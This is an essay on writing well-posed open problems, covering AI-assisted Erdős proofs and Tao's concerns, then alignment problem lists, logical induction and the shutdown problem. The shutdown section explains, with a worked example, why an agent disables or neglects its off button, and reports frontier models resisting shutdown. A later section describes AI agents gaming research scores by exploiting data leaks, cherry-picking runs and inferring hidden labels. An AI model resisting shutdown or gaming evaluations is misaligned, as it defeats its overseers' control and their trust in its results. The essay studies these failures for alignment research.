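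In early 2026 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus attempted 353 of the collection's Erdős statements and proved or disproved nine. These nine came from seven problems, only four of which Adamczewski and Bloom consider clearly settled. One of the other three concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, a term that can mean three different things. The system disproved one version and proved another, and the third is still open.

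The organisers also follow a random sample of 100 open entries. Of these, 17 now count as solved, including three that had already been solved in the literature. Other people have used the collection's statements to check famous results, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. OpenAI's formal Navier–Stokes proof also used the collection's wording, with only technical changes.

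### An Erdős problem with an easy answer

Erdős's problem 728 went wrong before anyone translated it. It uses factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. In words, the entry asked:

*Given any positive numbers ε and C, are there whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both greater than εn, such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! and a + b is greater than n + C log n?*

The Lean version, slightly rearranged here, expressed this faithfully:

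```
∀ ε > 0, ∀ C > 0, ∃ a b n : ℕ, n > 0 ∧
  a! * b! ∣ n! * (a + b - n)! ∧
  a > ε * n ∧ b > ε * n ∧
  a + b > n + C * log n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there exist", ∧ means "and", and the vertical bar means "divides".

If ε is less than 1, the choice a = n satisfies the divisibility condition, because a + b − n then equals b and both products are n! × b!. The remaining conditions only require b to be large. For ε = 0.1 and C = 3, a = b = n = 100 works, because 200 is greater than 100 + 3 log 100 ≈ 114.

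A larger ε needs a different trick, which is to set n = 1, a = m and b = m + 1 for any whole number m greater than ε. The second product divided by the first is then (2m)! / (m! × (m + 1)!), which is always a whole number. The last condition also holds, since log 1 = 0. The answer to the question as written is therefore yes, but the reasons are unrelated to what made the question interesting.

Erdős probably had a narrower question in mind. If a! × b! divides n! alone, counting the factors of 2 on each side shows that a + b can exceed n by at most a fixed multiple of log n. This suggests that he wanted to know what happens at about that distance from n, whereas the easy solutions go far beyond it or use n = 1. The corrected version adds an upper limit with a second constant:

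```
for every sufficiently small ε > 0,
∀ C > 0, ∀ C' > C, ∃ a b n : ℕ, n > 0 ∧
  a! * b! ∣ n! * (a + b - n)! ∧
  a > ε * n ∧ b > ε * n ∧
  a + b > n + C * log n ∧
  a + b < n + C' * log n
```

The first trick no longer works for every choice of constants. For example, if C′ = ε, choosing a = n would require εn < b < ε log n, which is impossible because log n is always less than n. The second trick fails because n = 1 now requires a + b to be both greater than 1 and less than 1. The repair also had to restrict ε, because if ε were 1, a + b would have to be greater than 2n, which is impossible under the new upper limit whenever C′ is 1 or less.

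In January 2026, AI systems proved that the answer to the repaired question is also yes. Mathematicians soon noticed that the proof closely resembled a 2014 paper by Carl Pomerance. Pomerance then showed in a short note that his methods also solve the problem. Nobody had connected the problem to his paper earlier, perhaps partly because the published question was not worth answering.

A human specialist would have recognised a = n as cheating and looked for the question Erdős meant. An automated prover can't be expected to do so unless it is instructed to. Its answer was useful here because it exposed the flaw, but an organiser who only counted accepted proofs would have recorded a solved Erdős problem.

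Problem 124 also had an unintended reading, though a less trivial one. In 2025 Boris Alexeev used the AI system Aristotle to prove the version on Bloom's website, with an argument at the level of a mathematics olympiad. A 1996 paper that Erdős co-wrote had posed a harder version, which the proof did not address. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version, and he thought it reasonable for Bloom to change the wording so that the entry stayed open.

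### First Proof

The First Proof project avoids both flawed entries and forgotten solutions by asking questions that its authors have already answered. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research, kept their proofs secret, and gave everyone a week to try. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reports that OpenAI thought its model had probably solved at least five, after withdrawing its claim to a sixth. The questions are in ordinary language, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that answers are hard to verify without expert review.

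The organisers ran the second round themselves, with four AI systems. Thirty referees read 39 proofs without knowing who had written them, with two or three referees assigned to each proof. On seven of the ten questions, at least one system's proof passed. The referees also judged the proofs' novelty, clarity and accuracy in citing earlier work, and they could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it.

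This is a much fuller assessment than a Lean check, but it takes far more work. At the same ratio of referees to papers, OpenAI's October release would have needed about 555 referees. First Proof also tests solvers without steering anyone towards unsolved questions, because its answers already exist. Bloom's website and Formal Conjectures, by contrast, include questions that mathematicians want answered.

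### Tao's objection

On 3 September 2026, Terence Tao used the Navier–Stokes problem to explain how an AI solution could harm mathematics. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof five days later. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) summarises Tao's six-part post. He imagined a company that searches for a solution with enormous computing power and keeps the process secret. The company would solve the problem, but in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

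The harm would be that people lose their reason to work on the problem. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed their method of building singularities in layers while Navier–Stokes was still open. Once a proof is known to exist, a mathematician will get less credit for finding another. If the existing proof is also unreadable, nobody learns the techniques that a human solver would have had to invent and explain.

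The next week, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Tao wrote that companies were mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". He added that a mere rumour about someone's work on a problem could now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. Researchers might therefore stop sharing promising ideas, which would be a serious loss in a field where people have long built on one another's unfinished work.

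Some people replied that mathematicians can always pose more problems. Carl Friedrich Gauss took a similar view of Fermat's Last Theorem, remarking that he could easily write down many such statements that nobody could prove or refute. But the history of Fermat's problem supports Tao's case. The problem became valuable because generations of mathematicians failed to solve it, which showed that their methods were inadequate, and because Ernst Kummer invented an important theory while trying. A new problem has no such history, and nobody knows yet whether working on it would produce anything useful.

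A better reply is that people can learn from an AI proof, much as chess players learn from computers, and there is already some evidence that they do. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes an AI result that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. While trying to follow Astra's disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture, Bloom found a more natural way to understand it and published a sketch.

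Checking and understanding a proof produced with AI can be slow. In August 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had answered a question from 1947 about the six-dimensional sphere, by showing that complex-number coordinates can describe it consistently. In *Transformation*, Kakaes quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, who thought the nearly 100-page paper was so badly written that it would take a while to check. Alexeev formally proved a version of the result, which made people confident that it was true, but Abouzaid said the effort to digest the proof had only just begun. Physics World reports a similar concern from the mathematician David Bessis, who argues that proofs written for Lean may give people less insight than new proofs usually do.

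AI systems may be able to do some of the explaining. The commentator who complained about OpenAI's October papers also reported that, at a colleague's request, Claude had written a better version of the paper on the unique games conjecture, a question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. If that works reliably, unreadable proofs are a temporary problem. But it would not restore the incentive to work on a problem that somebody has already solved, or reduce secrecy.

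The Navier–Stokes case supports Tao only in part. Ten weeks after OpenAI published its proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a proof for the unforced equations, although their written version was still incomplete. The first solution did not end work on the subject. But both men had been working on such singularities before OpenAI's announcement, and they also used AI. It is too early to tell whether young mathematicians will still choose the field.

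The European Mathematical Society's statement of 10 September was more favourable to the announcement than Tao had been to the prospect of it. The society joined in "admiration and celebration" but stressed that the proof closely followed a strategy by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. It thought mathematicians would have to settle new questions about authorship and credit. It was more worried that outsiders could not use OpenAI's model, which it called a major problem for open science and equal opportunities. Wider access would not answer Tao's objection, since more people using such models could exhaust the supply of good problems even faster.

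### Answers and methods

Tao's argument assumes that people list a problem mainly for the methods its solution will create. Hilbert thought much the same about Fermat's Last Theorem, and Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston's view that mathematicians produce human understanding. The assumption fits the Navier–Stokes problem well, because engineers already calculate with the equations, and knowing that an extraordinary arrangement of forces can produce infinite speed will hardly change their work.

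It fits the Riemann hypothesis less well, because the many results that assumed the hypothesis depend only on whether it is true. Bloom's website has both kinds of problem, along with many that nobody had thought about for decades. A quick AI solution to one of those probably does very little harm to mathematics.

Earlier lists seldom needed to specify whether the goal was an answer or a method, because a solver who had the answer could usually explain the method. Lean can certify that an AI system has supplied the answer, but neither Formal Conjectures nor Bloom's test requires an explanation. First Proof's second round came closest to requiring one, since its referees also graded how clearly a proof was written.

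## Writing alignment problems for other researchers

An alignment problem usually needs more than a true-or-false answer, because developers have to apply the answer to real systems. Researchers have published lists of such problems since at least 2014. Most entries are research programmes, and few include a criterion for what would count as a solution.

### The earlier lists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, published a technical agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein in 2014. It described the theory that engineers would need before they could trust a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Its topics included how to reason about mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet and how to build a machine that lets people correct it or switch it off. The agenda explained why each topic mattered, but its main topics were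 research programmes that gave a mathematician no way to tell when the work was finished.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, chose five problems that they considered ready for experiments. They illustrated each with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- It should not knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- It should not switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess.
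- It should learn whose belongings it may throw away, although it can seldom ask.
- It should try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It should cope when it moves from an office to a factory, where its old habits may be dangerous.

These examples would pass Hilbert's test of the man in the street, but the general problems behind them lack definitions. To penalise damage like the broken vase, one has to define a "change to the environment". If the robot loses points for every difference from the room's original state, it will also stop other people from moving things. One could instead compare the room with what would have happened if the robot had stood still, but a robot carrying a heavy box can do harm by suddenly stopping. A third idea is to penalise the robot for having many distinguishable outcomes within its control, but a switch that cuts off power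 to a million homes offers only two outcomes, so it would hardly count. Amodei and colleagues pointed out these failures and treated the search for a definition as part of the problem.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the five problems into small computer games. The learning system receives one score, and the researchers keep a hidden one that measures what they want. In one game, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner and traps it there permanently. Standard learning algorithms earned high visible scores but failed the games in which that score left out part of what the researchers wanted. The games provided an acceptance test for proposed solutions, but an algorithm that passes on a grid may still cause damage in other settings, such as breaking a vase.

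In 2024 Usman Anwar and more than thirty colleagues published *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, which describes 18 challenges and poses over 200 research questions. The questions typically ask how something works or how to improve it. They are useful to someone choosing a topic, but most have no single answer that would settle them.

### Current lists

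The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) arranges its questions by academic discipline, so that specialists can find the parts relevant to them. Some parts are much more detailed than others. *Our priority research areas* explains that this mostly reflects what the team has worked on so far, not what it considers important. *Learning Theory* sets out a research programme that aims to understand how training shapes a system's behaviour in new situations.

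AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* is more exact. Of its 34 sub-problems, about four name a result that would clearly settle them. One concerns debate, a proposed way for people to judge answers they could not check alone. In one version, a system called the prover breaks an argument into smaller claims, and an estimator says how likely each claim is to be true. AISI says this protocol stops a dishonest debater from winning merely by making the argument too laborious to refute, provided the argument meets certain stability conditions. But the only known way to build the estimator takes exponential time. AISI suspects this is unavoidable and asks readers to "prove the claim, or find a counterexample".

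Either answer would count under that wording. But proofs that a task has no fast algorithm usually rest on an unproved assumption, such as P ≠ NP, and the entry does not specify which assumptions AISI would allow. Another entry is about when it is possible to defend against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a system's behaviour. A theorem could answer this question for one kind of system but would not resolve the whole entry.

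AISI offers no reward for solving a problem on its list and names no one to judge solutions. It funds research in advance through grants, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round supported over 60 projects. As with DARPA's mathematical challenges, grants suit the vague problems better than the exact ones.

### A conjecture and a contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, has stated one of its beliefs precisely. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed informally that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* restates this for circuits that scramble 3n bits reversibly, so that one can always recover the input from the output.

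There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. A random output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so about 2ⁿ of these inputs should produce such an output. For n = 10, that is 1,024 inputs. The chance that a random scrambling has no such inputs is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit that has none presumably has some special structure. ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that accepts a short explanation for every circuit with no such inputs, but accepts no explanation for 99 per cent of random circuits.

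ARC had already discarded two wordings. The first concerned circuits that output 1 for every input, but a checker could try a few random inputs and ignore the explanation. The second removed this shortcut but still used ordinary random circuits, many of which give the same output for every input, so the coincidence was not surprising. Outsiders could work on the final version at once, and *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) appeared about three weeks later and showed how to strengthen the conjecture under an extra assumption.

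In its problem list, AISI asks researchers to prove this conjecture. ARC would be equally interested in a disproof, which might persuade it to change its research direction. ARC also suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the usual axioms, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. Researchers who follow AISI's wording may therefore be attempting an impossible proof, while ARC would be happy with a convincing checking program that nobody can prove correct.

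ARC has also set a contest that has all six parts of a problem statement. Entrants receive the weights of a random neural network and estimate the average output of each neuron in its last layer. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, published by the company that runs the contest, gives the score as

error × max(½, C/B)

where C is the computation used, B is the budget, and the lowest score wins. The simplest method is to run the network on N random inputs and take the average. Doubling N halves the mean squared error but doubles C, so above half the budget the score stays the same. Entrants have to find a better method instead of using more computation.

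The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* states the purpose of the challenge alongside the question. It explains that a highly capable system might recognise a test, so running the system on many inputs may not reveal whether it would ever undermine human control. ARC hopes to learn this from the weights instead, with random networks as a first step.

In the first phase, the best methods were mostly refined forms of sampling, which the rules allowed but ARC had hoped to replace. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to favour the methods ARC wanted. They also prohibited any computation that their meter could not count.

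| List or problem | Kind of entry | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agenda, 2014 | Mainly programmes | None |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Programmes | Proposed experiments; later, scores in grid games |
| *Foundational Challenges*, 2024 | Mostly programmes | None in common |
| AISI's complexity theory list | Mostly programmes, about four exact entries | Proof, for the exact entries |
| ARC's conjecture | Nearly well posed | Proof, which may be impossible |
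| ARC's contest, 2026 | Well posed | Error and computation used |

### Logical induction

MIRI's question about unproved statements eventually received an exact answer. Someone who has not calculated the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π would sensibly put the probability that it is a 7 at 10 per cent. Ordinary probability theory does not permit this, because anyone who is certain of the axioms must also be certain of everything that follows from them, so the probability has to be 0 or 1.

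In 2015 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues worked on a small, precisely defined version of the question. They took a sequence of numbers too large to calculate. The first digits of these numbers should follow a pattern common in tables of data, in which a fraction log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301 of the numbers begin with 1. The probability a good reasoner assigns to one of these numbers beginning with 1 should therefore approach 0.301, and the researchers found an algorithm that meets this test.

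*Logical Induction* (2016) started from a list of informal requirements for a good reasoner and formalized one of them, that nobody should be able to make unlimited money by betting against the reasoner. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea as a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probabilities are the share prices. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one.

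A trader is a reasonably fast program that places orders each day. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false that agrees with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits the market.

Suppose a program can quickly list statements that are all theorems but take years to prove, and their price stays at 50 cents. A trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect a dollar and buy the next. It never risks more than 50 cents of its own money, and its profits grow without limit. To meet the criterion, the reasoner must learn the pattern, so that the prices of later statements approach $1 before their proofs arrive.

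The definition of a trader needs one more restriction. A mathematical statement can refer to its own price, as in "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". A trader who buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or above would always win. If the price is 49 cents, the statement is true and the share pays a dollar. If it is 50 cents, the statement is false and the trader has sold a worthless share. No prices could meet the criterion if traders could repeat such bets. The criterion therefore admits only traders whose orders change gradually with the price. For example, a trader might buy one share at 49 cents, buy less as the price rises until the order reaches zero at 50, and then gradually move to selling one share at 51.

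With that restriction, one can always find prices at which a given trader stops trading. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader and sets each day's prices so that this trader cannot profit. Every trader is eventually included, so none can exploit the market.

This is why the criterion and the solution were found together. Nobody could know that the criterion could be satisfied until someone found prices that satisfied it, and the restriction on traders is exactly what the construction requires. Nobody could have given the criterion to an outsider in 2014 as a ready-made problem, because finding it was much of the work.

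There was still good reason to accept the definition, because formal versions of ten other properties on the list follow from it, although it is stated only in terms of trading. Mathematicians came to trust Turing's definition of a procedure in a similar way, once it agreed with Church's. However, the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and developers do not build today's AI systems around an explicit market of probabilities, so the result has contributed more to the theory of reasoning than to the safety of any particular system.

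### The shutdown problem

MIRI's question about switching off a machine has proved harder to settle. Soares, Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong stated it in *Corrigibility* (2015) as a search for a utility function, which gives every outcome a number that the machine tries to make as large as possible. A machine with the right function should meet five conditions:

1. It shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
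2. It does not prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. It does not build other machines that ignore the button.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal work.

Suppose a delivery robot scores 10 if it works all day and 3 if someone presses its off button at noon, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If it leaves the button alone, its expected score is 6.5. Disabling the button lowers its score by 1 but guarantees a full day's work, for a total of 9, so the robot disables it.

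Soares and colleagues considered compensating the robot for shutting down. With 7 extra points for obeying, the robot gets 10 either way and has no reason to spend a point on disabling the button. But suppose the wire from the button has broken. The robot scores 10 if it leaves the wire broken, because no signal arrives, and 9 if it spends a point on the repair, so it will not maintain the button.

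In *The Shutdown Problem: An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists* (2024), Elliott Thornley reduced the conditions to three. The agent must shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause the button press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proved that agents whose preferences satisfy several innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. One possible solution is an agent with no preference between a shorter and a longer working life. For example, such a robot would not sacrifice a point to work a full day instead of half a day.

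*Human Control* (2023) states the shutdown problem formally. The AI system acts, a person decides whether to request a shutdown, and the system decides whether to obey. The system solves the problem if the expected value of the outcome for the person is not negative. But wherever switching off does no harm, a system that immediately switches itself off and never does any work also meets this criterion.

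| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Thornley's three conditions | Whether it concerns idealised agents or trained language models |
| Definitions | A formal order of events in *Human Control* | An agreed test for "trying" to influence the button, and a standard for "competently" |
| Acceptance test | Expected value to the person is not negative | A test that also requires useful work |
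| Judge | None | Someone able to reject a trivial solution |
| Reward | None attached to the problem | Perhaps nothing essential |
| Deadline | None | Perhaps nothing essential |

Rival formal versions make the definitions harder to choose. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the AI system each know things the other does not, and giving either one more information can make the system defer to the person more or less often. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that existing statements of the problem, including formal ones, need substantial extra assumptions before they support warnings about catastrophe. It also finds that the proposed solutions make systems perform considerably worse, which matters if "competently" is one of the conditions.

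Experiments may eventually provide a better acceptance test. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish found that unfinished tasks lead some frontier language models to resist shutdown, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any recorded run of an AI agent into a shutdown test. Such tests can detect a system that resists shutdown, but they cannot show that a more capable system never will.

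### An alignment problem with a score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents an alignment problem that was already reduced to a number. People may one day have to supervise systems that are more capable than they are. As a stand-in, the experiment used a small language model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. The student learned from the teacher's unreliable labels, and the agents had to find a training method that made it perform as well as if the labels had been correct. The score was

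(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels. With a teacher at 60 per cent and a ceiling of 80, for example, a student at 75 per cent scores 0.75.

Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. Each could propose ideas, run experiments, submit predictions for scoring and read the others' findings. They did better when each started from a different broad direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas. The agents reached a score of 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the study's researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four published methods.

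The gap is impressive, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked for a combined 800 hours. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, which let them adapt to the test.

Their methods worked only partly on other tasks. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and programming. The best method improved results on both, while the other helped with mathematics but failed on programming. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

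The agents gamed the score in several ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They found accidental patterns in the data that revealed answers, repeated runs with different random settings and kept the luckiest result, and used the scoring service's replies to infer hidden labels. On the programming task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, a method that did not involve learning from a weak teacher. When the researchers blocked one trick, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was too low to be practical.

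In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a stricter design for ten faults, including deception and flattery of the user. Agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. Their score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. The design also included a benchmark that the agents never saw and a monitor that read their code before each run.

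The top-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, though those 28 had no chance to revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

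Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good measurements. If so, the scarce skill is writing acceptance tests. The two experiments support this conclusion for faults that we can already measure, but Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

### Rules for authors

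Before publishing a problem, an author should look for the most trivial answer that fits the wording. Erdős's problem 728 had one, and so does a shutdown problem that a permanently idle machine can solve. ARC searched for such answers and changed its conjecture twice. AI systems make the search much easier, because an author can ask several of them to prove the statement, disprove it and satisfy it in a useless way. If the statement still has two readings with different answers, the author can list them as two problems. Hilbert could have done this with the two conditions in his twenty-first problem.

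A problem statement should include a sentence about its purpose. That sentence might have prevented the charge that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a loophole, and it lets a solver recognise an answer that nobody wants. But a stated purpose has little effect on entrants if the reward depends only on a score. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore added a prize for the idea that most improves its understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour new ideas over carefully tuned constants and accept AI-written code if someone can decipher it.

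*A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey by one entrant, suggests why the extra prize was necessary. The entrant scanned 1,405 submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, almost none of which had a public explanation. The leading entrants published nothing, so a problem author who wants to learn the methods has to reward people for explaining them.

The author should also specify which negative answers count. Hilbert accepted impossibility proofs in principle, but proving his tenth problem unsolvable required a formal definition of an algorithm, which did not yet exist. Negative answers can be especially useful in alignment. For example, a proof that no practical inspection can find a certain kind of backdoor would show developers that they should not rely on inspection. The author should distinguish a counterexample from a proof that the axioms leave the question open.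 The Clay rules do not mention the second kind of result, but ARC half expects it. A failed experiment is weaker evidence than either, since no vehicle finished DARPA's first desert race in 2004, but five finished the second in 2005.

The problem statement should name the person or body that will apply the test, as DARPA did with its Chief Judge. ARC warns entrants that its meter for counting computation is easy to trick, and it reserves the right to disqualify them. An independent judge matters more in alignment than in mathematics, because a company that wants to release a system has a financial interest in hearing that it is safe.

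Finally, the judge should hold back a test from the solver. DARPA did this by revealing the 2005 route only two hours before the start, and the second Anthropic experiment did it with a hidden benchmark.

An author who followed these rules might write the shutdown problem like this, with figures chosen only for illustration:

*Find a training method for language-model agents that meets three conditions on hidden tasks. The agents stop at the first step after a shutdown request. They take no action that changes whether a request arrives, other than reporting or repairing a fault in the button. When nobody interrupts them, they complete at least 95 per cent as many tasks as agents trained without the method. A proof that no method in a stated class can achieve this also counts. The purpose is to keep control of agents more capable than today's, so the judges, who are independent of the developer,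 may reject a method that works only because the agents recognise the test.*

This version is much easier to judge than the original but also narrower. An agent could pass every hidden task and still resist in a situation the judges had not imagined.

### Three objections to the analogy

Critics can object that alignment lacks the settled concepts that make a mathematical problem exact. Hilbert could define a tetrahedron, but there is no generally accepted definition of a side effect or of trying to influence a button. Replacing these ideas with whatever is easy to measure might draw researchers away from the real difficulty.

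A field that lacks important concepts can still have a problem list, because finding a missing concept can be one of the problems. AISI hopes that formalising some intuitive ideas about AI security will help as much as the concept of entropy helped information theory. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton proposes a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network through its internal workings. Under this definition, roughly, a good explanation should let someone predict the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as they could by running it on samples with the same amount of computing.

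Logical induction shows that a search for a definition can succeed and how to judge the result. A definition gains support if it implies other properties that people wanted, or if independent attempts arrive at it. The shutdown problem does not yet meet that standard because its formal versions still conflict. An author can honestly list it as a request for a definition, along with examples that any definition must handle. The objection does apply to anyone who publishes a convenient score and calls it alignment.

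A second difference is that mathematicians and racing teams can try again. Plemelj's mistaken proof harmed nobody, and DARPA held another race. If a highly capable system escaped human control, researchers might not get a second attempt.

The usual reply is to divide the work so that researchers can make their mistakes before anyone deploys the system. They can check a theorem about debate many times and try a training method on small models first. Developers can also release a system gradually, as Waymo did with its cars, and correct faults as they appear. This works for faults that appear early, but not for a system that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave.

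Dividing the work into separate problems also leaves the assumptions that connect them untested. A theorem about debate may be correct while real arguments fail to meet its stability conditions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that optimisation tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. AI systems with similar training may also miss the same mistakes, so ten favourable reviews could provide little more evidence than one. A list can include the connecting assumptions as separate problems and require different kinds of evidence for each. That lowers the risk, but the first deployment of a much more capable system would still test some assumptions for the first time.

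The last objection is that there may not be enough time. Mathematicians took seventy years to solve Hilbert's tenth problem and almost a century to prove the Poincaré conjecture, while AI systems improve from month to month. Chen and colleagues describe a related danger. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about half an hour, but some faults may appear only after an AI system has worked for days. Research on those faults could then fall behind progress in capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

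Engineering contests are a more hopeful precedent. Every entrant failed to finish DARPA's first desert race, but vehicles finished the second nineteen months later. AI agents have further shortened the search for solutions to problems with a reliable score. They don't make slow experiments run faster, though, and people still have to decide what the score should measure.

An author who expects little time can at least choose problems whose answers would change a decision soon. AISI looks for problems in the gaps in its safety cases, so each solution supports a step that somebody needs. A quick negative answer can be as useful as a positive one, because developers can then abandon a method before they depend on it.
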